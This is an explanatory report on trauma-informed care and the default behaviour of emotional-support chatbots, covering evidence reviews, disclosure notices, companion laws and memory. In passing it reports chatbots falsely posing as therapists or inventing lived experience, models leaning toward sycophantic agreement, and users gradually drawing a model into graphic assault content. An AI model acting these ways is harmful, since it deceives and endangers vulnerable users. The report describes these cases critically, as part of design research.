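# Trauma-informed default behaviour for emotional-support chatbots

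## Trauma, trauma-informed care and emotional-support chatbots

Trauma-informed care means running a service on the assumption that some of its users have lived through trauma, and arranging it so that it does not harm them further. It began in mental health services and has since spread to schools, police departments and general medicine. An emotional-support chatbot is any conversational AI that people use for comfort or companionship, even if its makers built it for another purpose. Its default behaviour is what it does when neither the user nor the company that runs it has chosen otherwise. This includes whether it warns users before discussing a painful subject, how it answers someone who mentions an assault, and what it stores afterwards. Defaults matter because people tend to keep the settings they start with.

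### Trauma, PTSD and triggers

A widely used definition of trauma comes from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the US federal agency for mental health and addiction services. Its *Concept of Trauma and Guidance for a Trauma-Informed Approach* (2014) counts an event or a continuing situation as trauma if the person feels it as a threat to life or as harmful, whether to body or mind, and if it does lasting damage to their well-being or ability to function. Because the definition depends partly on how the person experiences the event, a list of terrible events can't determine who is traumatized. For example, two veterans may serve in the same war zone, and only one of them may come home with lasting harm.

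SAMHSA's *Practical Guide for Implementing a Trauma-Informed Approach* (2023) changed one word of this definition, so that trauma "may have" lasting effects, whereas the earlier text required them. A driver who recovers fully from a crash therefore counts as having had trauma only under the newer wording.

Surveys count events, so they fit the newer wording better. Kessler, Aguilar-Gaxiola and colleagues (2017), in *Trauma and PTSD in the WHO World Mental Health Surveys*, pooled interviews from 24 countries that covered 29 kinds of traumatic event. They found that 70.4% of respondents had lived through at least one, with an average of 3.2 per person. SAMHSA's guide puts the figure for the United States at 90% of adults. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, in *Posttraumatic stress disorder*, report a much lower figure from England's official 2023/4 mental health survey, in which 34.8% of adults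 had experienced a major trauma. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. The English survey asked a single question with a few examples, such as rape or a serious car accident, while the international interviewers went through their list type by type and included experiences such as being stalked or seeing fights at home as a child.

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis with three groups of symptoms: re-experiencing the event (in nightmares, intrusive memories or flashbacks), avoiding reminders of it, and constant alertness. The symptoms must last more than a month and cause serious distress or disrupt ordinary life. The Pan American Health Organization's fact sheet *Post-traumatic stress disorder* estimates that only 5.6% of people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop the disorder, or about 3.9% of the world's population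 at some point in their lives. The risk depends heavily on the kind of event. Kessler and colleagues found that the unexpected death of a loved one is very common but seldom leads to PTSD, whereas rape is less common but often does. Sexual violence and violence by partners together accounted for nearly 43% of the years respondents spent with the disorder.

A trigger, in the clinical sense, is a reminder that sets off such symptoms. The checklist in the English survey includes one question about how much people have felt very upset when something reminded them of a stressful experience, and another about bodily reactions to reminders, such as a pounding heart or trouble breathing. In everyday speech the word can mean almost anything upsetting, but clinical triggers depend on what happened to the particular person. PAHO describes them as the events, people or places that set off someone's traumatic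 memories. A stranger cannot easily guess them from the subject of a conversation. Retraumatization occurs when a situation resembles or revives an earlier trauma and brings back distress or symptoms.

### Where trauma-informed care came from

Trauma-informed care grew out of complaints about hospitals. At a conference SAMHSA convened in 1994, women who had survived abuse described how standard hospital practices had made them relive it. Maxine Harris and Roger Fallot, who worked on mental health services, gave the idea its lasting form in a short book, *Using Trauma Theory to Design Service Systems* (2001). They argued that services had long dealt with survivors without knowing about their trauma, so routine procedures could unintentionally repeat it. They wanted the whole organisation to change, including staff who don't treat anyone, such as receptionists.

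SAMHSA's 2014 document builds on their work. The agency brought together survivors, clinicians, researchers and policymakers, drafted a text from their discussions, and invited public comment, which drew just over 2,000 respondents. SAMHSA's longer manual, *Trauma-Informed Care in Behavioral Health Services* (2014), credits two large research projects with laying the groundwork for this approach. The Adverse Childhood Experiences Study examined the effects of childhood trauma on adult health in more than 17,000 Americans, and the other project studied violence, addiction and mental illness among women, along with services designed for them. The 2023 guide then set out steps for managers to put the concept into practice, from a first assessment of the organisation to staff training and evaluation.

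The framework is therefore a consensus, based on good evidence that trauma is common and harmful and on survivors' testimony that services can make trauma worse. A federal review summarized in *Trauma-Informed Care* (Nguyen-Feng, Behrens and Butler, 2025) found too little evidence to determine whether following the framework improves people's health.

### Four aims and six principles

SAMHSA asks four things of a trauma-informed organisation, and all four begin with the same letter: realize, recognize, respond and resist re-traumatization.

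Realizing means understanding that trauma is widespread and that puzzling behaviour may be a way of coping with it. A receptionist who understands this does not take offence when a patient refuses to sit with his back to the door. The equivalent for a chatbot is to stay civil when a user is suspicious or curt.

Recognizing trauma means noticing its signs. Clinics do this partly by asking patients standard screening questions. In a chat, a sign might be a user's remark that she has slept badly since an accident and jumps at every car horn.

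Responding means building knowledge about trauma into the organisation's rules, so that good treatment does not depend on who is on duty. A clinic trains everyone, including the person who greets clients at the door. A chatbot company would write its guidance on trauma into the product and check that the replies follow it.

The last aim, to resist re-traumatization, is the most relevant to defaults. SAMHSA gives examples from institutions, such as staff physically restraining a survivor of sexual abuse or putting a neglected and abandoned child in a seclusion room. A chatbot cannot do these things, but it can turn a romantic role-play into a scene of coercion that the user did not ask for.

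The six principles describe how an organisation pursuing these aims should act. SAMHSA deliberately calls them principles and does not prescribe a fixed set of practices, so each setting has to work out its own.

| Principle | What it asks for | In a clinic | In a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | People feel physically and psychologically safe, by their own idea of safety | A nurse asks whether the patient wants the door open or shut | The chatbot asks before it goes into the details of an assault |
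| Trustworthiness and transparency | The organisation makes its decisions openly | Staff explain who will read the patient's notes | The chatbot gives a straight answer about whether the company stores the conversation |
| Peer support | People who have lived through trauma help one another | The clinic employs a survivor as a support worker | The chatbot suggests a survivors' group and never poses as a survivor |
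| Collaboration and mutuality | Staff share power and decisions with the people they serve | Former patients sit on an advisory board | The chatbot asks whether the user wants advice or just company |
| Empowerment, voice and choice | People set their own goals and build on their strengths | A gynaecologist explains an invasive procedure step by step | The user can end a role-play at any moment without an argument |
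| Cultural, historical and gender issues | The organisation drops stereotypes and takes account of a group's history | Patients can choose a male or female clinician | The chatbot does not assume that every user can safely go to the police |

The advisory board and gynaecologist examples come from SAMHSA. The chat column applies SAMHSA's principles by analogy, and some of the analogies are loose. Peer support fits worst because SAMHSA defines peers by their own experience of trauma. A chatbot has no such experience and can only direct users to people who have it. Sharing power with users also takes much more than tactful wording. In SAMHSA's account, the people who receive a service help design and evaluate it, and a company would have to arrange that because a chatbot cannot.

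### Treatment and universal precaution

Trauma-informed care is not a therapy. Harris and Fallot wrote that trauma-informed services are "not designed to treat symptoms or syndromes" (quoted in Nguyen-Feng and colleagues). Treatments for PTSD, which clinicians call trauma-specific, target symptoms directly. In many of them, the patient recalls or narrates the event in a safe setting, sometimes with deliberate exposure to triggers. An organisation can offer these treatments without being trauma-informed. In *Trauma-informed care in child/family welfare services*, the Australian Institute of Family Studies describes an agency where a therapist delivers a sound treatment but the waiting room and the manner of the office staff undermine it. Conversely, a housing office can be trauma-informed without treating anyone. Following all six principles therefore doesn't show that a chatbot relieves PTSD,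 and good results from trauma therapies aren't evidence for the principles.

Universal precaution is the part of the framework that matters most for default behaviour. The phrase comes from infection control, where staff handle every patient's blood as if it might be infectious instead of guessing whose is. In trauma-informed care, it means that a service expects trauma among the people it serves and treats everyone with the same care. The American Academy of Family Physicians, whose statement Nguyen-Feng and colleagues reprint, tells doctors to work this way even when they know nothing of a patient's history, and says patients need not disclose it.

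A practical reason for this is that asking people about trauma misses some of them. The international interviewers ended their list of traumas by asking whether respondents had been through something traumatic that they had not mentioned because they did not want to talk about it. Kessler and colleagues call the number who said yes surprisingly large. People may also not know that they have PTSD. In England, Wilson and colleagues found that only 27.9% of those who screened positive for PTSD believed they had ever had it, and 18.9% had a professional diagnosis. A positive screen means enough symptoms to justify a clinical assessment, so some of these people would turn out not to have the disorder. A chatbot that took care only with users who declared a trauma would miss most of these people.

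Trauma-informed models do not all agree on screening. Harris and Fallot's model calls for screening everyone, and SAMHSA lists screening among the essential parts of trauma-informed work. Screening makes sense in a clinic that can refer patients to someone on site. Where there is nowhere to refer people, there is less reason to ask everyone about trauma and more reason to take precautions without asking.

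### The chatbots

People seek emotional support from three kinds of software. Older mental-health apps follow a script. They lead the user through reflective prompts, coping strategies or exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, and their designers have usually written or approved everything the app can say. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a persona to befriend, date or act out stories with. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built for any task, but people also use them for emotional support.

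Today's companions and assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and compose a new reply each time. The designer of a scripted app can read every line in advance and remove any that might hurt users, but the designer of a language-model chatbot can only influence how it tends to respond by default, then check how often it responds that way.

Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions to learn why people choose such systems over other people. Users valued a listener that is always available, does not know who they are, does not judge, and is not burdened by what they tell it. Someone might tell such a listener something they have told nobody else. The discussions also included worries about dependency and bad mental health advice. The study cannot show how common these views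 are, and Huang and colleagues caution that people who post on Reddit may not represent other users.

### Where a default is set

Several factors determine what a chatbot does by default. For example, if a user is writing a story with a companion app and the plot drifts towards a sexual assault, at least five factors affect what the chatbot does next.

The deepest is training. After a model has learned from text, its developer usually tunes it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate replies and the model shifts towards the kind they rate highly. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) argues that raters reward warmth and apparent empathy, and that this is one source of the model's habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. The paper draws on research from several fields and does not test the claim with an experiment. If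 it is right, a model left to its training will tend to go along with a user's story wherever it leads.

The operator's instructions come next. The operator is the company that builds a product on a model, and it may also have trained the model. The model receives these instructions before the user's first message, and users do not normally see them. One operator might allow graphic violence in fiction while another, using the same model, forbids it.

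Many products also run classifiers, separate programs that score messages for content such as sexual material or suicide risk. A classifier can block the assault scene or display a crisis line, whatever the model was about to write. If the product also has memory, meaning that it saves notes from earlier conversations and feeds them back to the model, a rape that the user disclosed in March can shape a story in June, for better or worse. Finally, the interface has content settings, age checks and stop buttons, and the default there is the option the company selected beforehand.

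Different teams, and often different companies, maintain these layers, and the layers can work against each other. Even if the model responds gently, a crude classifier may interrupt a user's disclosure to display a telephone number. Determining a chatbot's default behaviour therefore requires examining the finished product, not just the model.

### Effect size and risk of bias

Experiments on warnings and disclosure often report an effect size called *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. If people who read a warning average 54 points on an anxiety scale, people who read none average 50, and the standard deviation is 10, *d* is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

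Risk of bias is a reviewer's judgement of how far flaws in a study's design or conduct could have pushed its result in one direction. Reviewers rate the risk as high if, for example, participants chose their own group or many dropped out before the end. The result may still be true, but it deserves less confidence.

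## How well trauma-informed care is supported, and what carries over to chatbots

Two teams pooled the research on trauma-informed care in 2025. One found too little good evidence to say whether the care helps anyone, while the other found large benefits and recommended that services adopt it widely. They disagree mainly because they counted different things, so a chatbot designer who wants to use this research needs to know what each team counted.

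### Two syntheses from 2025

The sceptical result comes from the federal review mentioned earlier, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) published in 2025. Its reviewers, Nguyen-Feng and colleagues, found only 12 studies that met their criteria. The settings included primary care, psychiatric hospitals and residential homes. Most of the programmes trained staff, with training ranging from two hours to a series of sessions over a year. The reviewers judged all 12 studies to be at high risk of bias and rated the evidence insufficient for every outcome. Insufficient is the lowest of AHRQ's four grades and means that reviewers have no confidence in any estimate of the effect, so trauma-informed care might work well, do nothing or do harm.

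A draft that AHRQ circulated before publication describes each study, and its details explain why Nguyen-Feng and colleagues were so cautious. One study followed 42 African American patients at community clinics, many of whom had lived through Hurricane Katrina. Clinic staff in both groups received two hours of training on trauma, and patients in one group also had a care manager who phoned them over nine months. PTSD symptoms fell by 36 points on an 80-point scale with the care manager and by 26 points without. In such a small study, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Because staff in both groups were trained, the study could not show the effect of the training itself.

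In another study, primary care doctors took a six-hour course and 400 patients rated them. The average rating for rapport rose by 0.02 on a five-point scale. It had started at 4.87, so it had almost no room to rise.

The most striking result came from a state psychiatric hospital, where the use of seclusion and restraint fell by 82.3% after it trained staff, softened its rules and language, involved patients in planning their treatment and redecorated. The redecoration, which included warm paint, rugs and plants, was most strongly associated with the fall. But the five participating units were all in the same hospital and adopted the changes at different times, so ideas could easily have spread to units that hadn't yet adopted them. The study also didn't address missing data. None of the 12 studies reported on harms or unintended consequences.

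The favourable result comes from *Effectiveness of Trauma-Informed Care Programs* (2025), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 13 randomized trials published before July 2024. The average effect was *d* = 0.72 for programmes aimed at service providers and 1.03 for programmes aimed at recipients. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.03, which few psychological programmes reach, means that the average person in a programme did better than about 85% of those outside it.

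Part of the explanation is what the trials measured. *Effectiveness of Trauma-Informed Care Programs* describes the benefit as an improvement in trauma-related knowledge, skills and awareness, along with mental health. AHRQ's reviewers were looking for changes in patients' lives or experience of care, so they excluded any study that measured only what staff knew or believed. This was one of their most common reasons for excluding a study. A course about trauma should raise people's scores on a test about trauma, so a large effect there is unsurprising, and the course may still make no difference to patients.

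The two teams also seem to have admitted different programmes. AHRQ's reviewers excluded stand-alone PTSD treatments and wanted evidence that the service itself had changed. In their example, teaching a yoga instructor about trauma would not be enough unless the class was then run differently. The meta-analysis found larger effects in clinical settings, for mental health outcomes and for programmes with a medical component, as one would expect if some of the programmes included treatment. Requiring randomization probably also favoured courses and therapies, because researchers can randomize people to them fairly easily but need many organisations to test a change to a whole organisation.

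The two findings are therefore compatible. People can learn about trauma, and some programmes labelled trauma-informed help their participants, but nobody has shown that reorganising a service around the six principles makes its clients better off. That missing evidence would be the most relevant to a chatbot's defaults, because they are part of how the service runs, not a course or a treatment.

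### Therapies and whole services

Earlier reviews fit this explanation. In *Trauma informed interventions*, Han, Miller and colleagues (2021) searched for "trauma-focused" as well as "trauma-informed" studies, so the 32 they included are mostly about therapy. The most common therapy was eye movement desensitization and reprocessing (EMDR), followed by cognitive behavioural therapy. In EMDR, a patient recalls a painful memory while following a moving object or another rhythmic stimulus. One trial used it to treat fear of the dentist.

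Even with therapies included, the results were mixed. PTSD symptoms improved significantly in 11 of the 23 studies that measured them, depression in 9 of 16 and anxiety in 5 of 10. Such counts can understate a benefit, because small studies often miss real effects and these averaged 78 participants. Cognitive behavioural therapy did well in all five studies that used it, but that supports the treatment, not the six principles.

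Lewis, Bierce and colleagues (2023), in *Trauma-Informed Approaches in Primary Healthcare and Community Mental Healthcare*, reviewed only changes to whole organisations. They found six studies, none of them randomized. Staff in four studies felt readier to provide trauma-informed care, but the evidence conflicted on whether they behaved differently. In two studies, patients and staff said they felt safe. One study found better quality of life and less chronic pain, another found no effect on substance use, and three had conflicting results on mental health. No study measured harm. This review matches SAMHSA's idea of trauma-informed care most closely, and its results are much weaker than those for courses and therapies.

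A more favourable synthesis, *Effectiveness of Trauma-Informed Care Implementation in Health Care Settings* (2024), drew on 16 earlier reviews and endorsed SAMHSA's ten areas for organisational change, which include leadership, training and financing. However, it mainly examined which strategies help organisations put the approach into practice, and an organisation can do that successfully without its patients getting any better.

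### What researchers have studied in chatbots

None of these reviews is about chatbots. *Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens* (Kollig and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant review that is. It is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied without estimating how well anything works. The team searched three databases in August 2024, screened 25,857 results, followed up references and included 38 publications about 28 mental-health chatbots. To qualify, a chatbot had to be a separate app or website that worked without human involvement.

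None of the 38 publications cited SAMHSA's framework or any other version of trauma-informed care, so Kollig and colleagues looked for the framework's six principles instead. They counted the papers that used a principle's own words, such as "trust" or "safety", and then those that described something similar.

| Principle | Papers that name it | Papers that allude to it | Commonest allusion |
|---|---|---|---|
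| Safety | 8 | 32 | Warmth, empathy and a lack of judgement |
| Trustworthiness and transparency | 18 | 29 | Reliable and accurate replies |
| Peer support | 1 | 3 | Encouragement to seek support from other people |
| Collaboration and mutuality | 11 | 26 | Rapport between user and chatbot |
| Empowerment, voice and choice | 3 | 35 | User control over settings |
| Cultural, historical and gender issues | 2 | 25 | Accessibility |

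The figure of 25 for culture is misleadingly high because most of those papers dealt with accessibility, often through standard questionnaires about whether an app is easy to use. No paper explicitly discussed historical issues. Peer support was almost absent. A few chatbots pointed users towards other people, but no paper defined or measured peer support.

Many of the other entries are thin too. Most of the 11 papers that name collaboration do so because they used a questionnaire on the therapist-client bond that includes items about collaboration. Only one paper defined the principle it named, which was trust.

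Fourteen of the 28 chatbots had some kind of crisis feature, such as a list of helplines or software that looks for suicidal language. The others may have had one that went unreported. Researchers rarely tested whether these features worked. The review's search terms left out suicide, so it may have missed studies that focused on suicide.

The participants were not typical of people with trauma. They were mostly young and female, and 29 of the 38 papers recruited only outside clinics. Many studies excluded people with severe mental health problems, and just one focused on patients with trauma. So when these participants liked a chatbot's tone or felt safe with it, that does not show how a rape survivor would react.

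### From scripted chatbots to language models

Of the 28 chatbots, 16 followed rules, nine mixed rules with AI, and only one generated all its replies. The papers on the other two did not make this clear. Most were prototypes. Woebot and Wysa, two mental-health apps, were the commercial products that appeared most often. Companion apps and general assistants fell largely outside the review.

The studies' findings on users' preferences probably still hold, because they depend more on people than on the software. For example, users of several chatbots wanted to know what happened to their data, and some were put off when a chatbot made up a human life story for itself. People who dislike being deceived by a scripted chatbot will probably also dislike being deceived by a more fluent one.

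Findings about safety carry over much less well to language models. Some of the papers recommended text that professionals had written and checked beforehand, which prevents unexpected replies. Over several hundred messages, a user can gradually draw a language model into describing an assault in graphic detail. That cannot happen with a chatbot that offers only four buttons, so studies of such a chatbot could not have detected the problem.

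Some weaknesses of the older systems are also less serious now. Users complained of repetition and of replies that missed the point, and to avoid misunderstandings, designers limited what people could type. Current models understand free text far better, so there is less reason to impose that limit on users who want to tell their story in their own words.

The 38 papers also give conflicting advice on whether to offer anonymity or address users by name, and on whether a chatbot should seem human or be plainly a robot. Kollig and colleagues conclude that the field needs a shared framework and suggest that trauma-informed care could provide it. That would help researchers compare their studies, but designers could not use it to choose between the conflicting recommendations, because it allows both.

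### Are the principles too vague to test?

Critics can make a strong case that trauma-informed care is too loosely defined to test. The AHRQ draft examined 31 models and found no component common to all of them and no agreed definition of trauma. One clinic for pregnant teenagers turned the six principles into 37 separate changes. The review *Understanding Trauma-Informed Care Across Settings* (May 2026) proposes a new definition on the grounds that the field has no consistent one. Supporters can therefore always say that a failed programme was not properly trauma-informed, and nobody knows which part of a successful one to copy.

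The chatbot review has the same difficulty. Kollig and colleagues report that all 38 publications contained something in line with the principles, but they had required this for inclusion. They rejected 80 other papers at the last stage for failing their criteria, only three of them for lacking any such element. They counted round-the-clock availability as a form of safety and accessible design as sensitivity to culture. Almost any decently made chatbot will partly satisfy a framework this broad.

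Experts consulted by AHRQ's reviewers asked whether trauma-informed care adds anything to what most people would call good care. According to SAMHSA, it adds an awareness that the service itself can do harm. This awareness is an addition for a chatbot company, which might otherwise look for danger only in its users, but it isn't enough to identify which of the chatbot's behaviours are harmful.

A second objection is that trauma-informed care may teach people to see themselves as damaged. Psychologists use the term "concept creep" when words such as "trauma" gradually expand to cover milder experiences. Definitions of trauma in this literature vary widely. The main American psychiatric manual limits it to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, whereas Han and colleagues include distressing and stressful experiences generally, such as poverty and discrimination. Being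 fired in a humiliating way could count under the second definition but not the first. If a chatbot told everyone who mentioned such an event that they had been traumatized, some might come to expect lasting harm that they would otherwise have escaped.

The worry is plausible, but the reviews cannot confirm or dismiss it. AHRQ's reviewers planned to look for harms such as worsening symptoms and the displacement of proven treatments, but the studies did not report on them. The reviewers did not plan to look for changes in how people see themselves. The closest experiments are on trigger warnings, and some of them measured whether a warning makes people feel more vulnerable.

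This objection is weaker against universal precaution than it may seem, because the risk comes from labelling an experience as trauma, and a chatbot can behave carefully without doing that. A nurse who wears gloves with every patient does not tell each of them that they might have hepatitis. Similarly, a chatbot can ask a recently divorced user whether she wants to go over what happened without calling the divorce a trauma.

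Defenders of the principles argue that courtesy, choice and honesty need no clinical trial. Moore, the chief medical officer of a Californian health plan, comes close to this position in *Controversies in Trauma-Informed Care and Screening for Adverse Experiences*, calling universal trauma-informed care "patient-centered and sensible" while admitting that it lacks rigorous support. Moore is scathing, however, about the state's programme to screen patients for childhood adversity, which pays clinicians $29 per screening and has produced little evidence of better outcomes.

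The reply works for some defaults. A company should tell users truthfully whether it stores their conversations, even if a trial found that the truth made nobody feel better. The reply works less well for a default that could hurt people or takes something away from them. Warning users before every sad subject, asking them about their childhood and interrupting a conversation to show a helpline are all well meant, but any of them could still backfire.

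Vagueness is also less of a problem once a principle becomes a specific default, because an experiment can test the default even though it can't test a principle like "empowerment, voice and choice". For example, a company could randomly assign users to a chatbot that asks before going into the details of an assault or to one that does not, then compare how distressed they are and whether they come back. The result would be useful however trauma-informed care is defined.

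### Three grades of evidence

Since the evidence for particular defaults varies so much, it helps to grade each one by where its support comes from.

**Direct evidence** comes from studies of chatbots that tested the design choice in question, and there is little of it. Only one of the papers that Kollig and colleagues reviewed made personalization the main thing it tested. Its participants preferred to be able to customize a therapy chatbot's approach, appearance and style of conversation. This is direct evidence that people like having such choices, but it does not show that the choices prevent distress.

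**Transferred evidence** is a finding from clinics, research interviews or social media that someone argues also applies to chatbots. Suppose a company replaces the message "This content violates our policy" with something gentler, and cites a psychiatric hospital that softened its language and greatly reduced its use of restraint. The company has to argue that the hospital's finding also holds for an app.

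**Principle only** describes a design choice that follows from trauma-informed principles but that no study has tested. One example is directing users to a survivors' support group. One chatbot in the review, for young people with body image concerns, had a feature for finding support groups, but its study did not report whether anyone used the feature or benefited from it, so this design choice still counts as principle only.

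The grade does not measure how strong the evidence is. A small, biased chatbot study counts as direct evidence, but it may deserve less confidence than several careful experiments from another setting. A default graded "principle only" can still be a good idea, as with honesty about data storage.

### When a clinical finding transfers

Most of the evidence for chatbot defaults comes from other settings, so its value depends largely on whether it can reasonably be applied to chatbots. Four questions help to decide this, and the hospital example shows how to use them.

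The people studied differ from many chatbot users. The hospital's patients were psychiatric inpatients, many of whom had presumably not chosen to be there, while people who open a companion app choose to do so and can leave by closing it. The chatbot studies mostly recruited people outside clinics, so their results may be too optimistic for users who are seriously ill.

The hospital reduced restraint, which staff use on patients. Better training and calmer surroundings could plausibly make staff less likely to use it. A chatbot cannot restrain anyone, so the 82.3% figure has no equivalent in an app. At most, the study lends some support to the broader idea that a less threatening environment prevents confrontations. A finding about how people react to words on a screen would apply to chatbots more directly.

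In the study of clinic patients, care managers phoned people for months and could link them to other services. The one chatbot study that focused on trauma also had a clinician who checked patients' questionnaire scores and could call them. Asking about painful memories may be safe under those conditions but unsafe when someone is talking only to a chatbot late at night and it cannot send help.

Short studies may miss effects that appear only with repeated use. Researchers followed up the doctors' course after a month, and many psychology experiments last less than an hour, but people may talk to a companion chatbot every day for a year. A sentence such as "You don't have to tell me anything you don't want to" may reassure someone the first time and irritate them by the fiftieth, and a single-session study would not detect the irritation.

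## Telling users what the chatbot is, what it keeps and when it will change

A designer first decides what a new user reads before typing anything. SAMHSA's principle of trustworthiness and transparency applies to that decision and to every later stage of the account, including when the user leaves or the company closes the product. Researchers know a fair amount about how companion apps handle goodbyes and how users react when a companion changes, but much less about the reminders that a chatbot is an AI, which some lawmakers now require.

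### What to tell a new user

A chatbot should state at the start that it is an AI, although most people will already know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on persuasion in which one group saw an AI label before chatting and a control group did not. Afterwards, 98% of the control group correctly said they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% remembered seeing a label they had not been shown. Another group read a notice about the chatbot's intent to persuade, and this did make it less persuasive. A notice probably has more effect when it tells people something they haven't already worked out.

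New users are less likely to know what the chatbot cannot do. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* uses the term "therapeutic misconception" for users overestimating a chatbot's ability to provide psychotherapy. Simulated empathy and advertising that calls a companion chatbot "compassionate" can both cause this. Only two of the articles in the review raised the problem, so its prevalence is unclear.

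Users may also be wrong about who can read the chat. In an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, the Michigan State University media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo points out that companion platforms lack the legal confidentiality protections that apply to therapists. Even companies that offer treatment have misused what patients told them. Hepburn's *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* describes settlements the US Federal Trade Commission reached with the telehealth platforms Cerebral and BetterHelp after charging them with passing users' health information to firms such as Facebook and TikTok. If a user shares a laptop with a violent partner, that partner may be the most dangerous person who could read the chat.

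An opening notice can cover all this in a few lines: "I'm an AI, not a person or a therapist. I can be wrong, and I can't send help. The company stores our chats and some staff can read them. Anyone who uses this device may see them too. You can delete the chats in settings." The details have to match what the company does.

Many people who start using general assistants for other tasks turn to them for emotional support within days, according to *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026). Someone who signed up to fix a spreadsheet had little reason at the time to care who could read their chats. It therefore makes sense for the assistant to repeat the privacy line briefly when a conversation first becomes personal, after responding to what the user said.

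Direct evidence suggests that the AI label changes little for most people. The rest of the notice is based only on principle.

### Credentials and lived experience

By default, a chatbot should never claim to be a therapist or promise legal confidentiality. Hepburn describes lawsuits against Character.AI over two teenagers who had talked to characters presented as mental health professionals. One of the teenagers died by suicide. The American Psychological Association raised concerns about such characters with the Federal Trade Commission in early 2025. The same year, Nevada passed AB 406, which bars AI systems from independently providing mental health diagnosis or treatment, according to a summary in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026).

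Role-play makes this rule harder to apply, because users may ask for a therapist character knowing that it is fiction. The danger comes when a user brings a real problem to the character. If she starts describing her own nightmares, for example, the chatbot should briefly step out of the role to say that no qualified person is involved, so that she can decide whether to continue.

False claims of lived experience are tempting because they would probably encourage users to disclose more. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) cites a three-week study in which a chatbot that disclosed things about itself drew deeper disclosures from participants. A chatbot that claimed to have survived an assault might therefore get a survivor to tell it more than she otherwise would, but she would be doing so because of a lie and might feel betrayed on finding out. Kollig and colleagues' review found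 that some users disliked a chatbot's invented life story, even when it had nothing to do with trauma.

The case for banning these claims rests on principle alone. Under such a ban, a chatbot can follow the peer-support principle only by pointing users towards other survivors, which companion apps have done poorly. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, professionals who tried Replika found that it rarely directed users to outside support and set no time limits. One said she "could have spent all night on it".

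Directing users to other people matters more if chatbots are a poor substitute for company, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 participants, in which heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. But participants chose how much to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also covers a study that found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. A sensible default, also based only on principle, is to mention a survivors' group or a trusted friend as an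 addition to the conversation. If the chatbot offers the group as a reason to stop talking, the user may feel brushed off.

### What the companion laws require

In New York, a companion platform must tell every user that the chatbot isn't a person and "is unable to feel human emotion", and repeat this at least every three hours, as Higley reports. California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, requires three-hourly reminders only for users the company knows to be minors, and these must also suggest taking a break. Adults must get a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Both states also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services, and California requires companies to publish theirs.

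Lawmakers' reasoning, as Campos-Castillo describes it, is that people will depend less on a chatbot if something keeps reminding them that it isn't human.

### Do reminders work?

Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, dispute this reasoning in a February 2026 opinion paper that contains no new experiment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument, some parts of which are stronger than others.

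The best-supported claim about reminders is that attached users already know they are talking to an AI, so a reminder would not correct a false belief. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied teenagers who relied too much on AI companions and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress.

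Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could deepen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder that the listener is a machine might encourage them to confide more. That last step is the weaker part of the argument. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. They wrote more to Sam and found him more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots. Their answers to D12 did express stronger emotion. The study was small and covered fairly neutral topics such as work and health, but it suggests that people disclose less to a listener introduced as a machine. It's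 also unclear why a regular user would confide more after reading something she already knew.

The third claim is that reminders can hurt users. Some are sad that the companion who comforts them isn't human, and a notice could plausibly bring this up when they feel most alone. The paper's most alarming suggestion is that a user might try to leave this reality to join the chatbot. It cites a wish of this kind in the final message of a young person who died by suicide. That message shows that the idea can occur to someone in despair, but not that a reminder would cause it.

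Nobody appears to have tested regular reminders on companion users since. The nearest experiment is *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), which gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. It placed a small flag under replies with certain problems, including claims of human feelings or lived experience. Nearly all participants became more aware of possible harms and found the flags minimally disruptive, but their behaviour did not clearly change. One participant reported putting less emotion into messages after noticing how often the chatbot flattered her. The flags responded to particular replies, whereas the legally required reminders appear at set intervals, and the participants were not people who had turned to a companion chatbot while in distress.

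On this evidence, regular reminders probably do little for most users and may upset a few. Where the law requires them, the longest permitted gap is three hours, so the software can send one early, during a lull, to avoid interrupting someone who is describing an assault. The notice should come from the app rather than the companion, because a user may take the same words from her companion as a rejection. Where no law applies, the better default for adults is to skip timed reminders, answer truthfully whenever someone asks whether the chatbot is a person, and correct anyone who seems to believe it is. These recommendations rest on principle only.

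### Remembering a disclosure

A chatbot that remembers past conversations can spare people from repeating a painful story, but it can also bring the story up when they don't want it to. A user's stored account of a rape is a trigger specific to her, and if the chatbot mentions the rape unprompted, she has no chance to prepare or refuse.

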